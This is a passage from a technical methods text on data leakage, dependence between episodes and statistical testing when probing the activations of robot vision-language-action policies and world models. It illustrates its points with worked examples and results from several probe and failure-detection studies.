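Each episode also has its own background, such as the lighting and the position of the table. We assume that this background adds the same vector of 4,096 numbers to every activation in the episode, and that each activation also includes noise that changes from frame to frame.

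With a frame split, the researcher trains the probe on a random 80% of the frames and tests it on the rest, so each episode has about 80 frames in the training data and about 20 in the test data. The probe can learn which background goes with which coin toss, and it scores close to 100% because the test frames have the same backgrounds. With an episode split, the researcher trains the probe on 40 whole episodes and tests it on the other ten. The backgrounds in those ten are new, so the probe scores about 50% on average.

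A very simple probe is enough to produce this result. Let u_e be the background pattern of episode e, and let y_e be +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The probe adds up the patterns of the successes and subtracts those of the failures:

w = Σ y_e u_e

Suppose the numbers in each pattern have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the frame noise is just as large. For a test frame from an episode seen in training, that episode's own pattern adds about 4,096 to the score, with the correct sign. The other 49 patterns and the noise together add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 640. The episode's own contribution is more than six times that standard deviation, so the score almost always has the correct sign. For a frame from a new episode, the score consists only of the random part.

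### Why 50 patterns are so easy to separate

To label all 50 backgrounds correctly, a linear probe has to satisfy 50 equations, one per episode:

w · u_e + b = y_e

A linear probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can fit any of the about 10^15 ways to label 50 episodes as successes or failures, unless some of the episodes' patterns are combinations of others. That practically never happens with random patterns in so many dimensions.

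The probe needs only 49 dimensions, not 4,096, to fit every possible labelling of 50 random patterns. With 24, it can fit exactly half of the labellings, according to a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Compressing the activations to 64 dimensions therefore doesn't stop the probe from fitting arbitrary labels. A heavy ridge penalty doesn't either, because as the penalty grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the simple sum above.

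The risk is much lower when there are far more episodes than dimensions. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. In their main task, an agent must move between two rooms through a doorway. They trained a linear probe on a random 16,000 of 20,000 sampled frames and tested it on the other 4,000. The probe recovered the agent's position with an R-squared of 0.998. They acknowledge that this result does not measure generalisation to new episodes, because they split the data by frame and not by episode.

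The caveat is correct, but the leak was probably small. The frames came from a pool of 10,000 episodes, about two from each, and the activations have only 192 dimensions, so the probe could not have stored a separate background for every episode. Only about one test frame in 20 had an immediate neighbour in the training data.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two states are, and used it to choose the agent's actions. As a stricter check of their main result, they retrained the network without the 193 episodes that supplied the test's starting points and goals. The agent's success rate barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.7%. But the correlation between the network's ranking of possible plans and the true ranking fell from 0.68 to 0.58, a drop that wasn't visible from the success rate alone. Some of this drop may be ordinary variation between training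 runs, but leakage could also explain it.

### Labels that change within an episode

Suppose the robot grasps an object once in every 100-frame episode and later releases it. A probe can't predict "grasped" just by recognising the episode, because the label changes within it. But splitting the data by frame still leaks information between the training and test sets, because neighbouring frames look alike and usually have the same label.

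If 80% of frames are in the training data, 96% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A lookup that copied the label of the nearest training frame would make mistakes only around the two moments when the label changes. It would therefore be about 98% accurate without any information about what a grasp looks like.

A linear probe can benefit in a similar way. If the activations change smoothly, each one is close to the average of the one before and the one after:

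z_t ≈ ½ (z_{t−1} + z_{t+1})

A linear probe's prediction for the middle frame is then close to the average of its predictions for the two neighbours. With 4,097 parameters and 4,000 training frames, the probe can usually fit the neighbours' labels exactly, and the average of those labels is nearly always right for the frame between them.

Neighbouring activations in VLAs overlap heavily. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of 64 features from a long list. Their overlap scores imply that neighbouring time steps shared about 50 of the 64 features, compared with 14 to 20 for random pairs.

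This leak is usually smaller than the one in the coin-toss example, because probes can often decode labels such as "grasped" in new episodes too. If a probe scores 90% on new episodes, leakage can add at most ten points. The leak can be large when the activations don't contain the information the label describes.

In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed world models for velocity. Their models encode one still image at a time, and a still image without motion blur does not show how fast anything is moving. Yet when they first split the data by frame, a velocity probe reached an R-squared of about 0.86. They traced this score to leakage between adjacent frames and switched to splitting by episode. In their tests of four published models, every velocity probe then had an R-squared at or just below zero, while the position probes reached about 0.95.

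### Leaks that survive a careful split

Leakage is also common outside robotics. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, surveyed earlier reviews and found that leakage had affected research in 17 fields. One type they list is dependence between training and test samples. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars and found that complex models lost their apparent advantage over older logistic regressions once they corrected the errors.

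Many robot datasets cut one recording into several clips, so splitting a dataset by file may separate clips from the same episode. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *RoGSW4RLD* when they tested a system that reconstructs 3D scenes from DROID video. They had clips from 804 episodes and wanted to keep only the episodes in an existing test set, but that set listed clips. They removed the clip suffix from each name to recover the episode, then dropped the 306 episodes that were not in the test set. Checking for overlap with training data requires the same step, because a second clip from a training episode has a different name and would otherwise pass as new.

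When inputs cover several time steps, frames that are further apart also share information. MolmoBot also receives an earlier image and plans again halfway through each chunk of actions, so two consecutive activations can depend on the same image, and half of the first plan covers the same steps as the second. Removing immediate neighbours from the training data would not eliminate this overlap. The failure probe of Podolinsky and colleagues takes all activations since the start of the episode as input, so any split within an episode would put nearly the same history in both the training and test data.

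*WorldGuide* (2026), which probes a world model for signs of coming failure, cuts 16 windows of nine frames from each failed episode, eight of them from a short stretch before the failure. If the failure comes at step 120, that stretch is about 34 steps long, so the eight windows must overlap. The study keeps all windows from an episode in the same fold of its cross-validation (in which each part of the data serves as the test set once), so the overlap doesn't cause a leak between training and test data.

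#### Preprocessing

Researchers often rescale activations or compress them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If they compute the scaling or the components from all episodes, the test data influence the probe's inputs. To avoid this, the ALOHA study centred its data using only training episodes, and Podolinsky and colleagues fitted their PCA only on the training data. With cross-validation, as in *WorldGuide*, researchers have to repeat these steps in every fold.

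The effect on the score depends mainly on whether the preprocessing uses the labels. In the coin-toss example, scaling and PCA use only the activations, which contain no information about the toss, so they can't raise the expected score on new episodes above 50%. With real labels, they can somewhat inflate a true effect. For example, rescaling with the test episodes' own average could correct for a lighting change that a working monitor would have no data on in advance.

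Choosing dimensions by their correlation with the label can inflate test accuracy, even with an episode split, if the choice uses the test episodes. With 50 episodes labeled by coin toss, about 140 of 4,096 independent dimensions will correlate with the label by more than 0.3 in either direction by chance. If the researcher selects these dimensions using all 50 episodes before splitting them, the chance correlations also hold in the test episodes. A probe that combined the 140 dimensions could then classify those episodes almost perfectly.

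#### Choosing the best layer

Researchers may also train a probe on every layer and report the one with the best test score. Suppose a probe has no real ability and is equally likely to get each of ten test episodes entirely right or entirely wrong. It has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If 33 such probes, one for each layer reading in OpenVLA, made independent errors, the chance that at least one got eight or more right would be 84%. The best probe would score about 82% on average. With 100 test episodes, the best would still average about 60%.

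The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing the ridge penalty or an alarm threshold on the test set adds to the bias. If researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the successful test episodes trigger an alarm, the false-alarm rate on those episodes will be 5% by construction.

The solution is to split the episodes into three groups. Researchers train the probe on the first, choose the layer and settings on the second, and compute the final score once on the third. If there are too few episodes for this, they can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice of layer and settings inside each training fold.

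The second group also has to consist of whole episodes. RidgeCV, a common tool for choosing the ridge penalty, by default tests each penalty by leaving out one row, here one frame, at a time. It therefore tends to choose too weak a penalty, because a probe that memorises episodes does well on the left-out frame. If the test episodes are separate, this doesn't inflate the final score, but it can make the activations look less informative than they are.

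### How much data is an episode worth?

A correct split removes the inflation but does not fix the error bars. Five-fold cross-validation by episode tests each of the 50 episodes once, for a total of 5,000 test frames. If the probe is 80% accurate, the usual formula for independent observations gives a 95% interval of 80% plus or minus 1.1 points. But if the probe gets one frame of an episode wrong, it probably gets many others in that episode wrong too, so the interval is probably too narrow.

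The design effect, a correction from survey statistics, measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) r

Here m is the number of frames per episode, and r is the correlation between the probe's results (right or wrong) on two frames from the same episode. Dividing the total number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. With m = 100 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so 5,000 frames are as informative as about 163 independent ones.

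| Correlation r | Design effect | 5,000 frames are worth | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | ± 1.1 points |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 840 | ± 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 163 | ± 6.1 points |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | ± 11.1 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the width of the interval. At 0.3, a five-point difference between the probe and a simple baseline could easily be chance, although it would look overwhelming if every frame counted separately. (A comparison on the same episodes can be more precise if the two tend to fail on the same ones.)

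Recording more frames per episode hardly helps. If the researcher saved 400 frames from each episode and r stayed at 0.3, the 20,000 frames would be equivalent to 166 independent ones, only three more than before. Doubling the number of episodes would double the equivalent number of independent frames.

The stronger the correlation, the more accuracy varies between episodes. At 80% overall accuracy, an r of 0.3 means the accuracies of individual episodes have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The probe might be nearly perfect in many episodes and no better than guessing in others. Plotting each episode's accuracy makes this easy to see.

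### Intervals and tests by episode

The simplest correct confidence interval for accuracy treats each episode's accuracy as one data point. With 50 episodes and a standard deviation of 22 points across them, the standard error is 22/√50, or 3.1 points, which gives the same 95% interval of ± 6.1 points as the design effect. This works when the episodes have similar lengths. If they don't, researchers have to decide whether to weight frames or episodes equally. Long failed episodes would dominate the average if frames were weighted equally.

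AUROC and R-squared don't reduce so easily to one number per episode, so the usual method for them is the bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. Draw 50 episodes at random from the 50 tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the frames of each drawn episode and compute the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

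Li and colleagues scored 300 candidate plans in each of 100 episodes. To estimate an interval for one correlation, they resampled whole episodes, keeping all measurements from an episode together. The resulting interval, 0.695 to 0.759, is based on 100 episodes rather than 30,000 plans.

Bootstrapping can cause leakage if researchers resample the episodes before splitting them, because copies of the same episode can land in both the training and test data. They should split first or keep all copies of an episode on the same side. Resampling only the test episodes treats the trained probe as fixed, so the confidence interval leaves out how much the probe would change with different training episodes. With only ten test episodes, the bootstrap interval is unreliable and often too narrow.

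A permutation test estimates how often a probe would score this high by chance. Researchers shuffle the labels, retrain and retest the probe, and repeat this perhaps 999 times. If 9 of those 999 scores are at least as high as the score with the real labels, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01.

For a success label, a shuffle test has to swap outcomes between whole episodes. Shuffling the labels of individual frames would destroy the link between background and label that produced the leak. In the coin-toss example with a frame split, the probe would then score about 50%, and its original score of nearly 100% would look highly significant. After a shuffle by episode, it would still score nearly 100%, which would expose the leak. The test is therefore an easy way to check a pipeline that someone else wrote.

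Labels that change within an episode need a different shuffle. One option is to swap whole label sequences between episodes, after stretching them to the same length, which keeps neighbouring labels similar. Most episodes follow the same order, so the swapped labels will still be partly right. The test therefore shows whether the probe predicts the labels better than the task's typical schedule alone would.

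The same test can correct for choosing the best layer. In each shuffle, researchers train probes on all layers and record the highest score. They then compare the best score from the unshuffled data with these recorded scores. This accounts for the similarity between layers without having to estimate it.

No test can make up for having too few independent units. Li and colleagues' method raised the success rate over the original by 83, 91 and 95 percentage points on three separately trained models. They then applied a sign-flip test, which considers every way of reversing the signs of the differences. Three differences allow only eight combinations of signs, two of which are as extreme as the real result, so the p-value was 0.25, the lowest possible with three models however large the improvement. The test needs at least six units to get below 0.05. They reasonably relied on the size of the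 effect instead.

### When episodes are not independent either

Episodes are often not independent of each other either, although treating each one as a single unit assumes that they are. Grant and colleagues ran Pi0.5 with different random seeds on a task from LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks. It never succeeded in one range of 25 consecutive seeds, but it succeeded 23 and 20 times out of 25 in the ranges on either side. They attribute failures of this kind to particular arrangements of the objects. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of the same 25 episodes, so the arrangements were not impossible.

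Pi0.5 succeeded in 57% of all 75 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the chance that a given range of 25 would contain no successes would be less than one in a billion. A researcher who tested only the range with no successes would report a success rate of 0%, with an upper 95% limit of about 14%, which is far below the success rate on the neighboring seeds.

Even a large number of episodes may not be independent. In some tests of how prompts affect behaviour, Grant and colleagues ran 500 episodes per condition, 50 for each of ten tasks. The evaluation software started every episode of a task from the same initial state, so the 500 episodes covered only ten starting arrangements. This works for comparing prompts on those arrangements, which was the purpose, but it is weak evidence about others. In another experiment, they had 35 episodes in seven groups of five, and each group reused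 one recorded episode. They correctly reported these as seven clusters.

Kim and colleagues used only one clip per episode and resampled clips to compute their intervals. But their 256 episodes came from only 69 scenes, about 3.7 episodes per scene. If results within a scene had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1.8, and the 256 clips would provide about as much information as 141 independent clips. Resampling scenes instead of clips would have accounted for this.

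Dependence between episodes can also inflate a probe's score. If a success probe's data included the 75 Pi0.5 episodes, a random episode split would put most of the 25 failures from the bad range in the training data and the rest in the test data. The probe could then predict the test failures from the arrangement of the objects, even without training on any frames from those episodes.

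## When is holding out whole episodes not enough?

An episode split keeps each episode's frames together in either the training set or the test set, but two episodes can be nearly identical. If a simulator puts every object in the same place and a script moves the arm along the same path, frame 40 of one episode looks like frame 40 of the other. A probe trained on one episode can then label the other by matching frames, which is the leak that an episode split is meant to prevent.

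### Episodes that are near copies

Suppose a researcher runs a policy twice from each of 25 start states and holds out ten of the 50 episodes at random. For any test episode, the chance that the other run from the same start is in the training data is 40/49, or 82%. With five runs from each of ten start states, the chance that at least one of the other four runs from the same start is in the training data is over 99.9%.

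Holding out whole episodes is especially risky for success labels, because the start state can decide the outcome. Suppose about half of the 25 start states always lead to success and the rest always lead to failure. A probe that only recognises the arrangement of the objects is right on the 82% of test episodes whose start state also appears in the training data, and it guesses on the others, so its accuracy is about 91%. If the researcher keeps both runs from each start state on the same side of the split, the probe's accuracy is about 50%.

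A script without randomness produces identical episodes each time a deterministic simulator starts from the same state. Pi0.5 starts each action chunk from random noise, so its runs from the same state diverge, but their opening frames stay nearly identical. In a simulator, researchers can find these repeats before training by comparing the objects' starting positions across episodes.

LIBERO makes such copies likely. *Afford-VLA* (2026) notes that LIBERO's standard evaluation largely fixes the object layouts, cameras, initial robot state and scene appearance. In one set of LIBERO tests described in the last section, 500 episodes covered only ten starting arrangements.

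### What happens when the objects move

Two benchmarks from 2025, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, test policies on changed versions of LIBERO's scenes. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of the original tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), 1,525 of them move the target or add confusing objects, and 1,550 change the robot's starting pose. Under the official protocol, policies train only on standard LIBERO demonstrations.

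Changed layouts are among the hardest variants. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 87.8% of all variants and 96.2% of those with a new starting pose, but in only 58.4% of those with a new layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its policy lost 21.3 percentage points when the layout changed.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that success rates above 90% on standard LIBERO largely reflect mappings memorised from the training set. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), Kim, Yeom and colleagues moved the objects, and the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA, fell from 88.2% to 0.0%, which supports this conclusion. The support is weaker for Pi0.5, whose success rate fell from 92.3% to 48.8%, so it cannot have relied on memorised positions alone.

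These are tests of policies, but probes can fail in the same way. Kim, Yeom and colleagues also trained a small vision network on 450 LIBERO-Object episodes to predict how its image features would change, and probed it on 50 other episodes. They fitted each probe only on clips in which the target was close to its average position for the task, then tested it on clips from other episodes, with the target either close to that position or further away.

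| Label | Target near its usual position | Target further away |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the objects (R-squared) | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Which of ten objects is the target (accuracy) | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Movement of an object over the next 24 frames (R-squared) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| The robot's next 24 actions (R-squared) | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Both columns come from held-out episodes, so an episode split alone would not have exposed the difference. The drop in the score for the target's identity suggests that the probe partly inferred the object from its position. The score for the next actions hardly changed, so the size of the drop depends on the label. The vision network had trained on episodes with the target in both kinds of position, and only the probe had not been trained on the distant ones.

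LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO would allow a stricter test. Researchers could run a frozen policy on the benchmarks' altered layouts and score a probe without retraining it. If the policy had trained only on standard LIBERO, the layouts would be new to both the policy and the probe.

### Levels of hold-out

The unit that researchers hold out determines how far a good score generalises.

| Held out | What training and test data can still share | What a good score supports |
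|---|---|---|
| Episode | Start states, scene, objects, task | The label is decodable in further runs from the same starts |
| Start state | Scene, objects, task | It is decodable in other arrangements within the same range |
| Scene | Types of object, task, robot | It is decodable in surroundings that the probe has no data from |
| Object instance | Scene, task, robot | It is decodable for a new mug after training on other mugs |
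| Task | Often the scene and objects, and the robot | Several tasks share a readout that also works on another |
| Laboratory or robot | Types of task, and sometimes the policy | It is decodable with other cameras, lighting and operators, or on another arm |

Holding out the item in one row does not automatically hold out the items in the rows above it. LIBERO-Goal has a single layout, so a task split changes the instruction and the goal but not where the objects start. In LIBERO-10, a new task also brings a new scene and other objects. Kim, Yeom and colleagues left LIBERO-10 out of their probe tests on held-out tasks because of these extra changes and because R-squared was negative for every label they probed in their baseline policy. A report of a task split should therefore state what else changed with the task.

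To test RoGSW4RLD, their system for reconstructing 3D scenes, Kim and colleagues reserved all 1,026 DROID episodes from two laboratories for evaluation, so neither laboratory contributed training data. A probe study on DROID could do the same. But the 256 episodes Kim and colleagues finally tested came from only two laboratories, which is weak evidence about how much results vary between laboratories.

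### From held-out demonstrations to held-out tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested their success probes with both an episode split and a task split. Their main dataset has 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed LIBERO-Goal trajectories. The episode split, which they call the "demo split", groups trajectories by source demonstration and holds out some groups within each task. The "task split" holds out all trajectories of some tasks. They also used two other manipulation benchmarks, CALVIN-D and RobotWin.

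| Benchmark and features | R-squared, held-out demonstrations | R-squared, held-out tasks | Rank correlation, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, Pi0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 | not given |
| LIBERO-Goal, DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | not given |
| LIBERO-Goal, random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 | not given |
| LIBERO-Goal, Pi0 | 0.30 | 0.07 | not given |
| CALVIN-D, OpenVLA | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| RobotWin, Pi0.5 vision features | 0.87 | −0.85 | 0.11 |
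| RobotWin, Pi0.5 final vision-language layer | 0.84 | −0.93 | 0.18 |

RobotWin gives the best scores in the table on held-out demonstrations but the worst on held-out tasks, where a probe that always predicted the average label of the test data would do better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the CALVIN-D and RobotWin results are not evidence of robust transfer between tasks.

The LIBERO-Goal result holds up much better. Pi0.5 loses 0.19 on new tasks, but the random projection, an untrained baseline, loses nearly as much, so Pi0.5's lead only shrinks from 0.18 to 0.16. Most of what its features add over the baseline therefore carries over. This transfer isn't specific to VLAs, because DINOv2, a general vision network never trained to control a robot, transfers about as well.

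The shared layout may be part of the explanation, because a new LIBERO-Goal task still has familiar objects in familiar places. The loss of 0.19 likely arises because tasks look different from one another when almost finished, for example with an open drawer in one and a bowl on the stove in another. It probably doesn't come from losing each task's average label. A baseline that used only the task's identity had an R-squared of about zero even on held-out demonstrations, so these averages must have been similar.

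Zhang and colleagues report the best layer separately for each split of LIBERO-Goal, and they use different OpenVLA layers for the two splits of CALVIN-D. If they had chosen the layer on held-out demonstrations and used the same one for held-out tasks, the scores on held-out tasks could only have been the same or lower. The table may therefore understate the drop in scores from held-out demonstrations to held-out tasks.

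### Why R-squared can be negative when the ranking is partly right

R-squared falls when predictions are too high or too low overall, while a rank correlation depends only on their order. The RobotWin probes score badly on R-squared and slightly better than chance on rank correlation. Four invented frames from a new task show how this can happen.

| Frame | True value | Prediction | Error | True rank | Predicted rank |
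|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 4 | 2 |

The squared errors add up to 0.46. Always predicting the true mean of 0.5 would give 0.20, so

R² = 1 − 0.46/0.20 = −1.3

Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences d between the two ranks, which are 0, 2, 0 and 2 here:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2

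R-squared is low mostly because the predictions average 0.75 instead of 0.5. Subtracting 0.25 from each prediction raises R-squared to −0.05 and leaves the rank correlation at 0.2. If every prediction were exactly 0.4 too high, the probe would rank every frame correctly, with a rank correlation of 1, but R-squared would be −2.2.

Studies also differ in which mean they use for comparison. The usual R-squared uses the mean of the test data, which is not available when the probe is trained if the task is new. Kim, Yeom and colleagues use the mean of the training data instead. If that mean were 0.75, the predictions in the table would score −0.02 instead of −1.3. A study that reports a negative R-squared on new tasks should therefore state which mean it used.

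An error in level would make a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold raise too many or too few alarms on the new task. A few labelled episodes from that task could correct the level, but this would not be enough for the RobotWin probes. Their rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.18 mean that their predictions also barely follow the true order. If their Pearson correlations are about as low, even the best correction of level and scale would raise R-squared to only 0.01 to 0.03.

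### Why some readouts transfer

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their progress probe transfers much better in simulation. They trained it and several other monitors on three of six tasks, tested them on the other three, and repeated this for all 20 ways of dividing the tasks. The table gives AUROCs for whole episodes.

| Monitor | What it measures | All six tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
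| Progress probe | Progress, from activations | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Likely outcome, from activations | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | How unusual the activations are | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FIPER, image part | How unusual the images are | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER, action part | Uncertainty in the planned actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |

The progress probe, SAFE and this version of FAIL-Detect all use activations of the same policy, so the difference between them must come from how they use those activations. A monitor that looks for unusual activations has a problem on a new task, where activations are unusual even when nothing is wrong. Progress means the same thing in every task, so a probe for it has a better chance of transferring.

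However, elapsed time could account for part of the 0.900, as it could for the 0.909, because a score based only on elapsed time would transfer to any task in which failures run longer than successes. The 20 divisions are also not fully independent, since each task is unseen in ten of them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measured transfer early in the episode, where elapsed time helps less. Despite its name, ActProbe doesn't use the policy's activations. It uses two numbers computed from the actions that the policy outputs:

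- **Temporal consistency error** is the average squared difference between two successive plans over the steps they share. A policy that plans 16 actions and executes eight has eight steps to compare.
- **Action chunk magnitude** is the length of the current plan when written as a single vector, and is large when the policy commands large movements.

A small recurrent network combines these numbers with the time step and an encoding of the task description. Huang and colleagues trained it by labeling every step with the outcome of its episode.

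For seen tasks, Huang and colleagues divided each task's episodes into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. For unseen tasks, they tested on all episodes of three LIBERO-10 tasks or seven tasks from RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. Each task had up to 50 episodes. The scores are AUROCs computed from only the first quarter of each rollout.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, simpler version: seen | SAFE, simpler version: unseen | ActProbe: seen | ActProbe: unseen |
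|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, LIBERO-10 | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.801 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.809 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Pi0.5, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| Average | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.738 |

The two detectors perform equally well on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks SAFE's score drops by 0.117 and ActProbe's by only 0.022. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the activations reflecting both the scene's appearance and the policy's behaviour, which makes a detector trained on activations overfit to the scenes in its training tasks.

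One of their experiments with ActProbe supports this explanation. They added the gripper's position and velocity to ActProbe's inputs. On seen tasks, the early score changed by three points or less. On unseen tasks, it fell from 0.730 to 0.626 for OpenVLA and from 0.733 to 0.689 for GR00T, but did not change for Pi0. The gripper's position depends strongly on the task, so the extra inputs probably gave the detector something task-specific to learn. The experiment's baseline scores also differ from those in the table by up to about three points, so differences between detectors that are smaller than this mean little.

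In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, SAFE lost only 0.034 on unseen tasks. Those tests used a different benchmark and different tasks, but the loss may also have been small because they scored whole episodes. By the end of an episode, a failed robot has often been stuck for a long time, which looks similar in many tasks. Early in the episode, recognising a difficult task or scene helps a probe more. If this explains the small loss, early scores are the better test of whether a probe has learned the training tasks.

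ActProbe can also transfer between policies, which a probe on activations normally cannot do, because two networks don't encode the same information in the same directions. After training on GR00T's rollouts, it reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.70 on Pi0.5's rollouts, depending on the task type.

The evidence for transfer to a real robot is much weaker. Huang and colleagues applied the simulation-trained detector, ActProbe, to a humanoid robot, with 12 trials on each of two new tasks. They counted a trial as right if the detector raised an alarm on a failure or no alarm on a success. ActProbe was right in six trials on one task and five on the other. That was better than the other detectors tested, but on each task, always raising an alarm or never raising one would have done at least as well. One of those two strategies must be right in at least six of 12 trials, because every trial is either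 a failure or a success.

### Episodes that the policy has already trained on

Even when the probe's training and test data are completely separate, the episodes in both may come from the policy's own training data. A policy that has fitted a demonstration closely can produce different activations on it than on a new episode of the same task. For example, if the policy has memorised which action follows each frame, a probe for the next action would score higher on those episodes than on new ones.

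To avoid this, Kim, Yeom and colleagues kept 44 of their 442 real-robot episodes out of policy training and used them for every probe on the real-robot policies. They balanced these episodes by task, object, layout, length and recording order. The resulting dataset is small, with 24 episodes for one task and ten for each of the other two. A test set made from a quarter of these episodes would contain only 11, from three tasks.

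On the real robot arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their progress probe on the same 360 trajectories they had used to fine-tune Pi0.5. This doesn't inflate their results, because they tested the probe on 120 new rollouts. If the activations on the fine-tuning data were unusual, the probe would probably do worse on the new rollouts. But the overlap could be a problem for an alarm threshold set on such demonstrations. If the probe's estimates are more accurate on those demonstrations than on new episodes, the threshold will be too strict and successful rollouts will trigger more false alarms than intended.

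Whether the overlap matters therefore depends mainly on the test data:

- If the test episodes are new to the policy, the score is a fair estimate for new episodes, whatever data the probe trained on.
- If the policy trained on the test episodes, the score describes only how it processes familiar data. It is likely to be most misleading for labels close to what the policy trained to output, such as the next action or a phase defined by the gripper command.
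- If a policy trained for a long time on few demonstrations, it has had more opportunity to memorise them than one that processed a large dataset once.

Researchers can train a probe on some of the policy's training episodes, then test it separately on other episodes the policy trained on and on episodes it did not, all from the same tasks. The difference between the two scores estimates how much testing on the policy's training data inflates the result. Researchers may not know which episodes a released policy trained on, in which case recording new ones is the safest option.

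Held-out tasks can also be new to the probe but not to the policy. In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues had fine-tuned Pi0.5 on 500 trajectories of every task, including those they held out from the probe and called unseen. Their result supports the claim that an existing probe can monitor another task the policy was trained on. It does not show that the probe would work on a task that is new to the policy, where failures are more likely and a monitor is more useful.

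### When a task split is unnecessary

Many monitors need to work on only one task. If a robot puts bowls on plates all day, its failure probe doesn't need to work on drawers, and training the probe on other tasks may even make it worse. For such a monitor, the relevant RobotWin result is 0.87, provided that the held-out demonstrations resemble the episodes it will be used on. The test should vary whatever will vary in use, such as the start states, the lighting and the particular bowls. If the robot always starts from the same few arrangements, even near copies of the training episodes are a fair test, but the result applies only to those arrangements.

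Some labels also have no meaning outside their task. "Drawer open" is undefined in a scene without a drawer, and a stacking task has no "pour" phase. Other labels mean different things in different tasks. "Place" could mean setting a bowl on a plate in one task and pushing a tool into a slot in another. A probe that learned the first meaning well may then fail on the second task because the same label refers to a different event.

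When a probe fails on held-out tasks, the activations may still contain information about success. The probes on RobotWin predict success well within the tasks they trained on, so the information could be present in every task but lie along a different direction in each. One way to check is to train a separate probe for each task and compare the probes' weights. If the directions differ, a researcher can still claim that success is decodable in each task, but not that the policy has a general representation of success that one linear probe can read.

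## What else could a high probe score be reading?

A clean split between training and test data stops a probe from recognising particular episodes, but it doesn't remove correlations that hold in both sets. When a robot picks up a bowl, its fingers close, its arm is where the bowl was, and roughly half of the episode has passed. A probe trained on the label "bowl grasped" could respond to any of these cues and still score highly in a new kitchen.

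Researchers can test such rival explanations with a baseline that predicts the label from the nuisance variable alone, which shows how high a score that variable can produce. They can also run a control that changes the data so that the variable no longer predicts the label.

| Rival explanation | Baseline | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Predict the label from the step number | Compare frames from the same step, or make the event happen at an unusual time |
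| Task identity | Predict the average label of each task | Compare frames from the same task |
| Gripper state | Predict the label from the gripper's opening | Force the gripper open or closed |
| Arm pose | Predict the label from the joint readings | Move the arm and the object independently |
| General image content | Train the same probe on a vision network that never controlled a robot | Compare the policy's network before and after robot training |

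General image content differs from the other four because a probe that relies on it may give correct results about the world, but its score is weak evidence about robot policies in particular.

### Predicting the label without the activations

MolmoBot, OpenVLA and Pi0.5 do not receive the step number, so a probe on their activations can pick up elapsed time only indirectly, for example from how far the arm has moved along a familiar path. A clock baseline is still necessary because it shows how well the step number alone predicts the label.

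Task progress is the clearest case. In their paper on decoding progress, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.95 for a linear probe on Pi0.5. The probe predicts 1 − t/T, the fraction of a successful demonstration that remains at step t of T. A clock that uses only the task's average length μ would predict 1 − t/μ, and its error would be

(t/T) × (T/μ − 1)

If the lengths of the demonstrations have a standard deviation of c times their average, the mean squared error is about c²/3. The label runs evenly from 1 to 0, so its variance is 1/12, and therefore

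R² ≈ 1 − 4c²

With c = 0.1, the clock reaches 0.96 without any images, but with c = 0.3 it reaches only 0.64. The 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the demonstrations varied in length. The paper acknowledges that its label conflates elapsed time with task completion.

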